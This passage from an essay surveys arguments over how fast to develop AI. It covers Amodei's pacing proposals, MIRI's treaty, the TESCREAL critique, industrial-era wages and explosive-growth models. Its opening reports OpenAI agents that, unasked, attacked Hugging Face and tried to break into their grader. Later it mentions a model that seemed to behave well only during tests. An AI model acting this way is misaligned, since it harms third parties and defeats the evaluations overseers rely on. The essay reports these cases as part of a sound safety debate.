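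The second was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Nobody had asked the agents to attack, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is his own judgement and depends on models becoming more capable without becoming better behaved.

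He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. None of these steps would stop companies from training new models.

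Amodei says that when people proposed a slowdown in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He therefore believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

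On this account, premise 3 can be true at one time and false at another. If waiting in 2023 would have taught researchers almost nothing, haste added almost no danger then, but it adds much more now because waiting would teach them a lot. The argument is good, but it assumes that lessons from today's models will still apply to much more capable ones, and that a year or two is enough to learn them. Amodei also knows that delay harms people, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

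### What the proposals would buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a link between capability and safety. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The last principle would let regulators block models that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

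Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

These measures would delay AI development by much less than a year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the delays with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day period would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if companies complied throughout. The six-week training delay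 would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime.

These medians are very uncertain, and they leave out the power to block models. A strict regulator could use that power to impose years of delay, and a lax one might never use it. Most of the time Amodei wants would therefore have to come from blocking models, the principle whose effect is hardest to predict.

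Lifland thinks even a year or two would not be enough. He expects making the risk very small to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants developers to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He calculated that if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. He compared the policy to easing off the accelerator slightly while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some politicians also want to go further, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright.

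### Altman, Hassabis and Musk

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon" and that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He argued that with these and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He wanted developers to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and keep it from becoming concentrated with any one person, company or country.

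Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used the phrase "radical abundance" in an interview with *Wired* the same month. He said that if everything went well, AGI would cure terrible diseases and find new sources of energy, and people would begin spreading to the stars around 2030. As an example of abundance, he said cheap clean energy would end many conflicts over water, because desalination already works but takes a lot of energy. That August, he told the *Guardian* he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory longer and do more scientific work with it first.

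In a conversation with the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in November 2023, Elon Musk predicted that AI would eventually be able to do every job, and that people would then have a "universal high income" instead of a universal basic income. He has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20 per cent.

All three men describe what happens if AI goes well. Their forecasts are poor support for developing it quickly, because the pace affects whether it goes well.

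They seem to accept this, at least in public. After the September essay, Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* by the newsletter writer Alberto. It is easy to endorse a slower pace while it is only a proposal, but OpenAI also promised to admit independent evaluators, and outsiders can check whether it does.

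### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. In "My techno-optimism", an essay he published a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he agreed that technology has done immense good but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. He called his alternative defensive accelerationism, or d/acc (the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "differential").

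Clean indoor air is a good example. Better filters and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne viruses would protect people in a building from both ordinary flu and a new engineered virus. They work even if nobody has identified the attacker, and air filters are hard to use as weapons.

Many other technologies are much harder to classify. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a thief exploit them. La Nación reports that Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and the list would have been just as useful to an intruder. Whether such a tool favours defence depends on who gets it first and how quickly people install the repairs. AGI is the extreme case, because a system that can do nearly all intellectual work can do both the attacker's work and the defender's.

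So d/acc is good advice about what to build alongside AGI, but it includes little about how soon to build AGI itself, beyond the suggestion that the defences should come first. Building them first takes time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin discussed a way to gain time by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. He had roughly the same amount of time in mind as Amodei, but a far blunter way to get it.

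The physicist Michael Nielsen treats this as a general problem in his essay on how to be a "wise optimist" about science and technology. A deep understanding of nature gives people power that they can usually use for good or bad ends. Nuclear physics led to both cancer treatment and the hydrogen bomb, and nobody could have discovered only the part that treats cancer. Nielsen thinks a wise optimist takes the dangers as seriously as the benefits and works to make safety advance along with power.

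Markets provide some safety on their own. Airlines lose passengers when planes crash, so they pay for safe planes. But a company that prevents a pandemic can't charge everyone it keeps from falling ill, so it will tend to spend too little on prevention. Andreessen is right that markets are good at discovering what customers want, but companies can't charge for much of the safety that matters most here.

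### Warning of a danger while building it

Critics struggle to understand why people who warn that a technology might kill everyone would build it. Amodei answers that not building it would either deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. He adds that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, so a careful company can make the world safer by taking part.

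Whether a careful company reduces the risk by competing depends on how its presence affects everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time if it reached AGI first, and a careless one 20% of the time. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it competes and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15%. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry and raises each figure by five percentage points, the risk returns to 20%, and any larger increase would make the careful company's participation harmful.

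Amodei believes Anthropic mostly has the opposite influence, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators fits his theory well. But admitting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with giving up months of a lead, so OpenAI's promise doesn't show that rivals would also follow a company that slowed down.

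Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards are too low to justify the tradeoff.

The history of the industry supports the critics on this point. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with AGI. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to put more emphasis on safety. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. That July he launched xAI, saying he would have preferred a pause but didn't think it was realistic. Each founder may have been right about his rivals, but together they turned a field with one clear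 leader into a race between several well-funded companies.

In late 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a position he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". It holds that companies should stop and employees should quit even if nobody else does. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it unlikely, so much of the hope of a good outcome depends on what companies do without one. Mowshowitz regards this as Alexander's strongest point. Alexander also argues that, without a pause, the most safety-minded companies should be in the lead, and that their withdrawal would prevent this. Mowshowitz disputes this second argument. He is unsure of the overall effect, but expects moderate versions of SURA to help even without a global pause.

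Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that such a plan amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the race. Both rest on the argument that AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should get there first. His objection is serious because every competitor can use this argument, and most of them sincerely believe it. Outsiders therefore need evidence besides a company's own opinion of itself, though the objection doesn't prove that all competitors are equally careful.

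That applies to Anthropic, which has been preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that bound every company equally would protect its commercial position. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, accused the company of quietly circulating a draft federal bill. He said the bill would have let the government halt training only by proving an imminent risk to a court, made each order expire after 45 days, and stopped states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans. But Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The company may have changed its view, but lawmakers would do well to judge it by the bills it supports.

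Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes something less drastic than quitting for good. One company would stop its capabilities work, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if its rivals didn't follow. It would lose some of its lead if they kept going, but it would learn how they respond to a pause instead of having to guess.

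## The critics who reject the case for speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a temporary pause by one company is far too little. They are the co-founder and president, respectively, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and they want every country to stop working towards superintelligence. Other critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, think talk of superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful, diverts attention from harm that AI companies are already doing and helps to justify their power. Both groups oppose rapid development, but each rejects most of the other's reasons.

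### A worldwide ban

Yudkowsky and Soares put their thesis in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The full version, in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI. This leaves open the possibility that people might one day learn to build one safely.

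AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out the critics' reasoning. Engineers start a modern AI system with billions of random numbers, and a training program adjusts these until the system gives good answers, so nobody designs its behaviour line by line. Nor can anyone tell from the resulting numbers what the system will pursue in a new situation. Training may therefore leave it with drives that produced good behaviour at the time but lead to different behaviour later. Similarly, humans evolved a taste for sweetness because it led them to eat energy-rich food, but they later invented sucralose, which is sweet and has no calories.

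A superintelligence with strange drives could harm people without hating them, just as people destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose a conflict with such a machine for the same reason that anyone loses to Stockfish, a chess program. People can predict that Stockfish will win even though they can't predict its moves.

Most AI researchers would accept that nobody can yet read a system's goals from its numbers. The sucralose comparison is less secure, because it shows that a training process can miss its target, but not that it will nearly always miss by enough to kill everyone. Developers can also test a system against their plan, find a fault and train it again, which evolution could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a capable system might behave well only during the tests, and they cite a model that seems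 to have done so. Their near-certainty is justified only if such failures persist in every much more capable system, whatever developers try. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, wrote in the *Times Literary Supplement* that things were worrying, but not nearly as worrying as the book suggests.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building superintelligence slowly with current methods would still kill everyone, only later. Slowing down would help only if researchers used the time to find methods that worked. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would happen soon, so they propose a treaty with no end date.

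*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual sums that a computer performs. Countries would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, where an international agency could inspect them. One H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hidden group of 16, running constantly at full speed, would therefore need

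10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years, to reach the training limit. But better algorithms get more capability from the same computing power, and a clever enough discovery could make the limit useless. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore ask for a ban on research as well. They admit that this would be a real loss.

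Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIRI, develop the plan further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would let people keep using existing AI but halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The halt would be severe, limiting training to about a quarter of the computing power used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The researchers acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI and that America would give up its lead. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

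Enforcement could be the draft treaty's largest drawback. If sanctions failed, the treaty would let member states sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had never joined. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because they consider one superintelligence about as dangerous as a full nuclear war. But a strike on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, so someone who thinks the danger from AI is serious but far from certain has much more reason to hesitate than they do.

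### Bans, pauses and a slower pace

A ban lasts until its conditions are met, a pause ends on a set date unless it is renewed, and a slower pace lets the work continue throughout. Developers must therefore show that the work is safe before a ban is lifted, but when a pause runs out, its supporters must show that the work is unsafe. The open letter that Musk signed in March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

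In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, has collected more than 71,000 signatures. In its own polling, 64% of respondents agreed with the demand and 5% supported the status quo, according to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*. People often agree with a poll's sponsor, but probably not by enough to explain that gap.

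The second condition goes beyond safety, since the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. The Statement doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or how much support counts as strong. It also leaves companies free to build AGI as long as they stop short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would halt development earlier, because an AGI that could do AI research might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years.

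The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" makes a much smaller request. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed it in July 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

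They wanted government help because AI companies face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But each does better by racing, whatever the others do, so a promise to slow down means little unless rivals can check it. The tools in the letter would let them do so.

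The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the signatories at only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Soares welcomed the letter but called "pace" a weasel word. He wanted the signatories to ask for the option to stop, and said that engineers with similar doubts about a bridge would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this, but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. He was probably right, since one OpenAI employee who signed opposes stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

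In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to pace development together. They wrote that such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres object to the goal of building AGI at any speed. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they group together seven movements whose initials form the acronym:

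- Transhumanism aims to improve human beings with technology.
- Extropianism is the movement that Max More led.
- Singularitarianism looks forward to a Singularity like Kurzweil's.
- Cosmism hopes to spread minds through the universe.
- Rationalism is an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking.
- Effective altruism tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.
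- Longtermism treats the far future as a leading moral priority.

Gebru and Torres start with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve the human race by controlling who had children and who used IQ tests to rank people. They say a second wave of eugenicists had the same aim but hoped to achieve it through genetic engineering and individual choice. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards.

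Gebru and Torres argue that the other six movements grew out of transhumanism or share its members, funders and hope that greater intelligence will bring utopia. People from these movements then founded, funded and staffed the companies trying to build AGI. Gebru and Torres conclude that the old prejudices survive in those companies, whose systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. In the paper's abstract, they argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the companies avoid accountability.

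*Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that fear of an apocalypse has driven believers to try to build AGI first, rather than stopping them. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic partly fits that description.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan doubts that the acronym explains anything. It covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky, a transhumanist and the central figure of Rationalism, wants to ban the machine that Andreessen wants to build as fast as possible. Many effective altruists mostly give money for malaria nets. Gebru and Torres can correctly reply that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both treat machine intelligence as the most important thing in the world. But if a shared ideology leads one man to accelerate and the other to call for a ban, it can't explain much about the race between companies.

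Another problem with the claim of descent is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. The geneticist Ronald Fisher was a committed eugenicist, but scientists still use his statistical methods to test medicines. Similarly, the first version of a 2023 Microsoft paper on GPT-4 took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 editorial that psychologists published during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book that linked race and IQ. The source is embarrassing, but the definition only mentions abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience.

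Gebru has better evidence about the present. In 2018, she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about up to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. According to Time, her institute also studies the poorly paid workers, many of them in poor countries, on whom the AI industry depends. These harms are real and just as serious no matter what Huxley or anyone in the industry believed about transhumanism.

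The best part of Gebru and Torres's paper may be its practical advice, which doesn't depend on its historical argument. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks. An engineer can test a program that reads X-rays against a list of things it should do, but nobody could write such a list for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Their advice would rule out AGI but still allow a good deal of medical AI.

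Some critics take the charge of longtermism too far. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down is a "form of murder" as longtermist, on the grounds that he uses a promised future to justify sacrifices today. But his examples are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which kill people now, so someone could accept his claim without caring about the far future. The problem with the claim is that he counts the lives AI might save but not the deaths it might cause.

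### What the critics dispute among themselves

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes how bitter the dispute between the two groups has become. Researchers who study present harms have accused those who fear extinction of elitism, arguing that rich people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI that would reach them. That may be a fair guess about some people's motives, but extinction would also kill the poor.

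A more testable charge is that fear of extinction crowds out concern about present harms. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and America, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed some participants headlines about AI catastrophe. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Legislators might respond differently, since they have limited time and a bill on one subject can displace a bill on another.

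The critics differ more in their remedies than in their worries. MIRI's treaty would leave existing AI in use, including the systems that Gebru and Torres consider harmful. Rules on bias and working conditions would do little to stop a superintelligence. Gebru and Torres also distrust concentrated power, and an agency that inspected every large group of AI chips in the world would be very powerful. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares would allow some specialised AI, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, so both groups could accept a future with useful, limited systems and no AGI.

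### British wages in the Industrial Revolution

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson object to premise 2, that the gains would reach most people. Their book *Power and Progress* (2023) argues that the gains from new technology have never spread automatically. Wages rise when employers want more workers, which usually happens only if the technology creates new tasks as well as automating old ones. Workers also need enough bargaining power, through unions, votes or laws, to win a share of the profits.

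Higher productivity alone isn't enough to raise wages. Suppose 100 weavers at a cotton mill make 1,000 yards of cloth a day, and new machinery lets 20 weavers make 2,000. Output per weaver has risen from 10 yards to 100. But a twenty-first weaver would have no machine to run and would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to raise wages to attract one. That changes if mill owners build so many new mills that they have to compete for weavers, or if the weavers can threaten to strike.

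Acemoglu and Johnson apply this to early industrial Britain. Parliament banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824, employers could prosecute workers who left their jobs, and very few workers could vote. Later in the nineteenth century, railways and other new industries created new kinds of work, while workers won unions, factory laws and the vote.

The wage figures seem to support them. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), estimated these changes:

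| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

If the two measures are comparable, workers' share of output in 1840 was about 77% (1.12/1.46) of its 1780 level. For example, a share of 60% would have fallen to about 46%. Over the full 120 years, however, output per worker rose about 2.8-fold and wages about 2.5-fold, so workers eventually received most of their share of the growth.

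Economic historians disagree about how bad the first period was. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson (1983) thought real wages had nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein (1998) found that most working-class families gained less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark (2005) found larger gains than Feinstein did. Much of the difference comes from how they estimated workers' living costs, such as bread, clothing and rent.

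They also disagree about the cause. Allen himself mainly blames a shortage of capital. Industry needed so much investment that profits took a growing share of income, and wages caught up once owners had reinvested enough. England's population also doubled between 1801 and 1851, which increased competition for jobs, and the wars with France made food more expensive. Bargaining power probably explains the later gains better than it explains why wages began to rise. Wages were already rising in the 1840s, but most working men in the towns got the vote only in 1867, and unions gained secure legal status in 1871.

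Techno-optimists can point out that in earlier centuries such rapid population growth would probably have made people poorer, and that by 1900 almost nobody would have wanted to undo industrialisation. But 60 years is longer than a working life, and a weaver who lost his trade in 1800 died before most of the gains arrived. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments and companies to direct technology towards tools that make workers more useful, which doesn't require a ban or a slower pace.

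### Nuclear power and the victims of caution

Techno-optimists can reply to both groups that most past alarms about technology were false, and that restrictions also harm people. If people in 1800 had slowed industrialisation to protect weavers, their great-grandchildren would have been poorer. Andreessen's best example, civilian nuclear power, has strong evidence behind it.

The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, mostly by replacing coal. Germany decided in 2011 to close all its reactors after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2019) estimated that replacing nuclear power with coal and other fossil fuels killed about 1,100 more people a year. In Japan, shutting reactors made electricity more expensive, so people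 heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) estimated that this caused at least 1,280 deaths in the country's largest cities by 2014. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

Caution was only one reason that countries built fewer reactors than they had planned. American utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Safety rules added to the costs, but less expensive rules would not have raised demand.

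The German case is the clearest because it involved working reactors with decades of safe operation behind them. Critics of nuclear power could see how often reactors failed and how many people the failures killed. Nobody has a comparable record for AGI. Nuclear power's good record also comes from an industry with licences, inspections and thick containment buildings. The Chernobyl reactor, which caused the worst accident, had no such building. The example is therefore a good argument for keeping safe reactors open, but it does little to justify exempting builders from having to show that their reactors are safe.

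Yudkowsky and Soares also use nuclear technology as a precedent. Their treaty borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which international inspectors check that countries with reactors aren't making bombs. In their annotations, they credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons. Nuclear inspectors have a fairly clear threshold to check, since most power reactors need uranium enriched to about 5% and a bomb usually needs about 90%. Computing power is a much cruder guide to how dangerous an AI system is. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the world could not survive a single failure of their treaty, though it has survived four failures of the nuclear treaty.

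The harm done by a false alarm depends heavily on how long people act on it. In 1974, biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they feared creating new diseases. They met at Asilomar in California the next year, agreed on precautions and went back to work, and governments relaxed the rules as the fears came to look exaggerated. The alarm was mostly false, but it did little harm. Germany, by contrast, closed its last reactors in 2023, in the middle of an energy crisis and long after the evidence of coal's harms was clear. A techno-optimist therefore has a much stronger case against an open-ended ban than against a short pause or a slower pace. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for the restriction that would do the most harm if they were wrong, so they need much better evidence of the danger than someone who wants to wait six months.

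## Whether AI would bring radical abundance

Many critics of rapid development accept some version of premise 1, that advanced AI would bring the promised goods. But economists disagree widely about how much AI would add to output. Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that it would raise annual American growth by about a tenth of a percentage point over the following decade. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, thought that AI able to replace human workers could plausibly raise world growth from about 3% a year, at which output doubles every 23 years, to more than 30%, at which it doubles in less than three.

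### How AI could speed up growth

AI can make tasks cheaper. A program can translate a contract for a few cents instead of $200, for instance. AI can also make people better at work they still do themselves, for example by pointing out a tumour that a radiologist missed. And it can do research, including research on AI, so that each generation of systems helps engineers build a better one.

Erdil and Besiroglu base their argument on the fact that a country can double its machines within a few years but not its workers, so the extra machines soon add very little. If AI can do the workers' jobs, they argue, investment can supply both. The extra output then pays for more AI workers, and those that do research make all the others more productive.

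They write output as *Y* = *A* × *K*ᵝ, where *K* is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent β is 1 if doubling the machines doubles output, and lower if something else, such as land, runs short. Research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. The estimate they use for the American economy implies that 1% more research effort raises the level of technology by only 0.32% in the long run. Growth still accelerates if

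β + 0.32 > 1,

so β only has to exceed 0.68. If β is 0.9, for example, doubling the inputs eventually multiplies output by 2 to the power 1.22, or about 2.3. Because output more than doubles, the economy can afford the next doubling sooner.

They also estimated what an AI worker might cost. A human brain may perform the equivalent of about 3 × 10²² operations a year, and a dollar of 2023 hardware could perform about 2 × 10¹⁸. Matching a brain would therefore take

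3 × 10²² / (2 × 10¹⁸) = 15,000

dollars of hardware. At that price, the economy could grow by 30% a year if it invested about 20% of its income, an ordinary rate for a rich country, even if technology stood still. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is within the range of expert estimates, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The figure also leaves out robots. On the other side, the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

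### When growth would accelerate without limit

Good's intelligence explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the simplest case. If improvements get harder, growth in the machine's capability slows towards zero. If they get easier, the first doubling might take a year, the next six months and the one after that three months, and capability would become infinite within two years.

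In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. Trammell and Korinek call them Type I and Type II in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises forever but output is finite at every date. This happens if machines do every task in producing goods and technology keeps improving, because each reinvested dollar earns a steadily higher return.

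In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date. Suppose output is proportional to *A* × *K*ᶜ, and machines do all the research, producing new ideas at a rate proportional to *K* × *A*ᵈ. A negative *d* means that past discoveries make new ones harder to find. Output then explodes if

(1 − *c*) × (1 − *d*) < 1.

In today's economy *c* is about a third, because people still do most of the work in production. The research estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use corresponds to a *d* of about −2.1. The left side is therefore about 2.1, and there is no explosion even if machines do all the research. But *c* rises as machines take over production too, and once it passes about 0.68 the condition holds. On these figures, AI that could only do research would speed up growth for a while, and AI that could also take over production might set off an explosion. The returns to research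 on AI itself could be better than the average for the economy, which would make the condition easier to meet.

Output cannot become infinite, so a mathematical explosion should be read as growth that accelerates until it reaches a limit the equations leave out. Aghion and colleagues suggested that such a limit might come early because growth may depend less on what people are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

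### The bottleneck calculation

That idea comes from the economist William Baumol, who pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day. Factories had become far more productive, so a concert cost much more relative to a shirt. As some things get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to the things that don't.

Suppose tasks that make up half of all spending become free, in unlimited amounts, and the people who did them move to the other half. Each remaining task now gets twice as much labour. How much total output rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, *s*, which measures how easily one good can replace another:

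- If *s* is 0, goods can't replace one another at all, like the left and right shoes of a pair. The scarcest one determines output, so output doubles.
- If *s* is 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each good. Half of the goods are now at twice their old level and half are unlimited, which gives 1/(½ × ½ + ½ × 0) = 4. Output quadruples.
- If *s* is 1, the free goods can make up for any shortage of the others, and output has no upper bound.

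In general, when a share *a* of tasks becomes free and *s* is below 1, output rises by a factor of

(1 − *a*) to the power −1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of tasks that become free | *s* = 0 | *s* = 1/3 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so making all of it free would raise output by at most about 4% at these elasticities, unless the free software also automated other work. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same formula to argue the opposite. They calculate that with an elasticity of 0.5, automating 90% of tasks would raise output a hundredfold, even though people would still do the other 10%.

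They chose 0.5 because studies of the American economy put the elasticity between capital and labour between 0.45 and 0.87. But those studies measure how easily machines replace workers. The elasticity between tasks, such as replacing a hip operation with free software, may well be lower. They also warn that unlimited amounts are an idealisation, and estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

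The formula gives the size of the gain but not its speed. A fourfold rise means growth of 32% a year if it takes five years, and 7% if it takes twenty. Most of the gain also comes from automating the last few tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first 1% of tasks raises output by 2%, while going from 98% to 99% quadruples it.

Much therefore depends on whether the last tasks are harder to automate than the first. If AI takes over another 1% of the original tasks every year, growth is slow at first and explosive at the end, as Erdil and Besiroglu expect. If it takes over 5% of the remaining tasks each year, because those tasks keep getting harder, output grows by about 11% a year and never accelerates. An AGI that could do nearly all intellectual work would take over many tasks quickly. But it might not be able to repair roofs until there are robots capable of it, or prescribe drugs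 until the law allows it.

### Two models with very different forecasts

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models an economy in which investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI do more tasks, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power. In the model, growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% while automation is under way. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%.

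Three assumptions were added to the model to slow economic growth: AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors doubted that full automation was possible, and workers who lost their tasks never found others. Growth in the model still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew in their best years.

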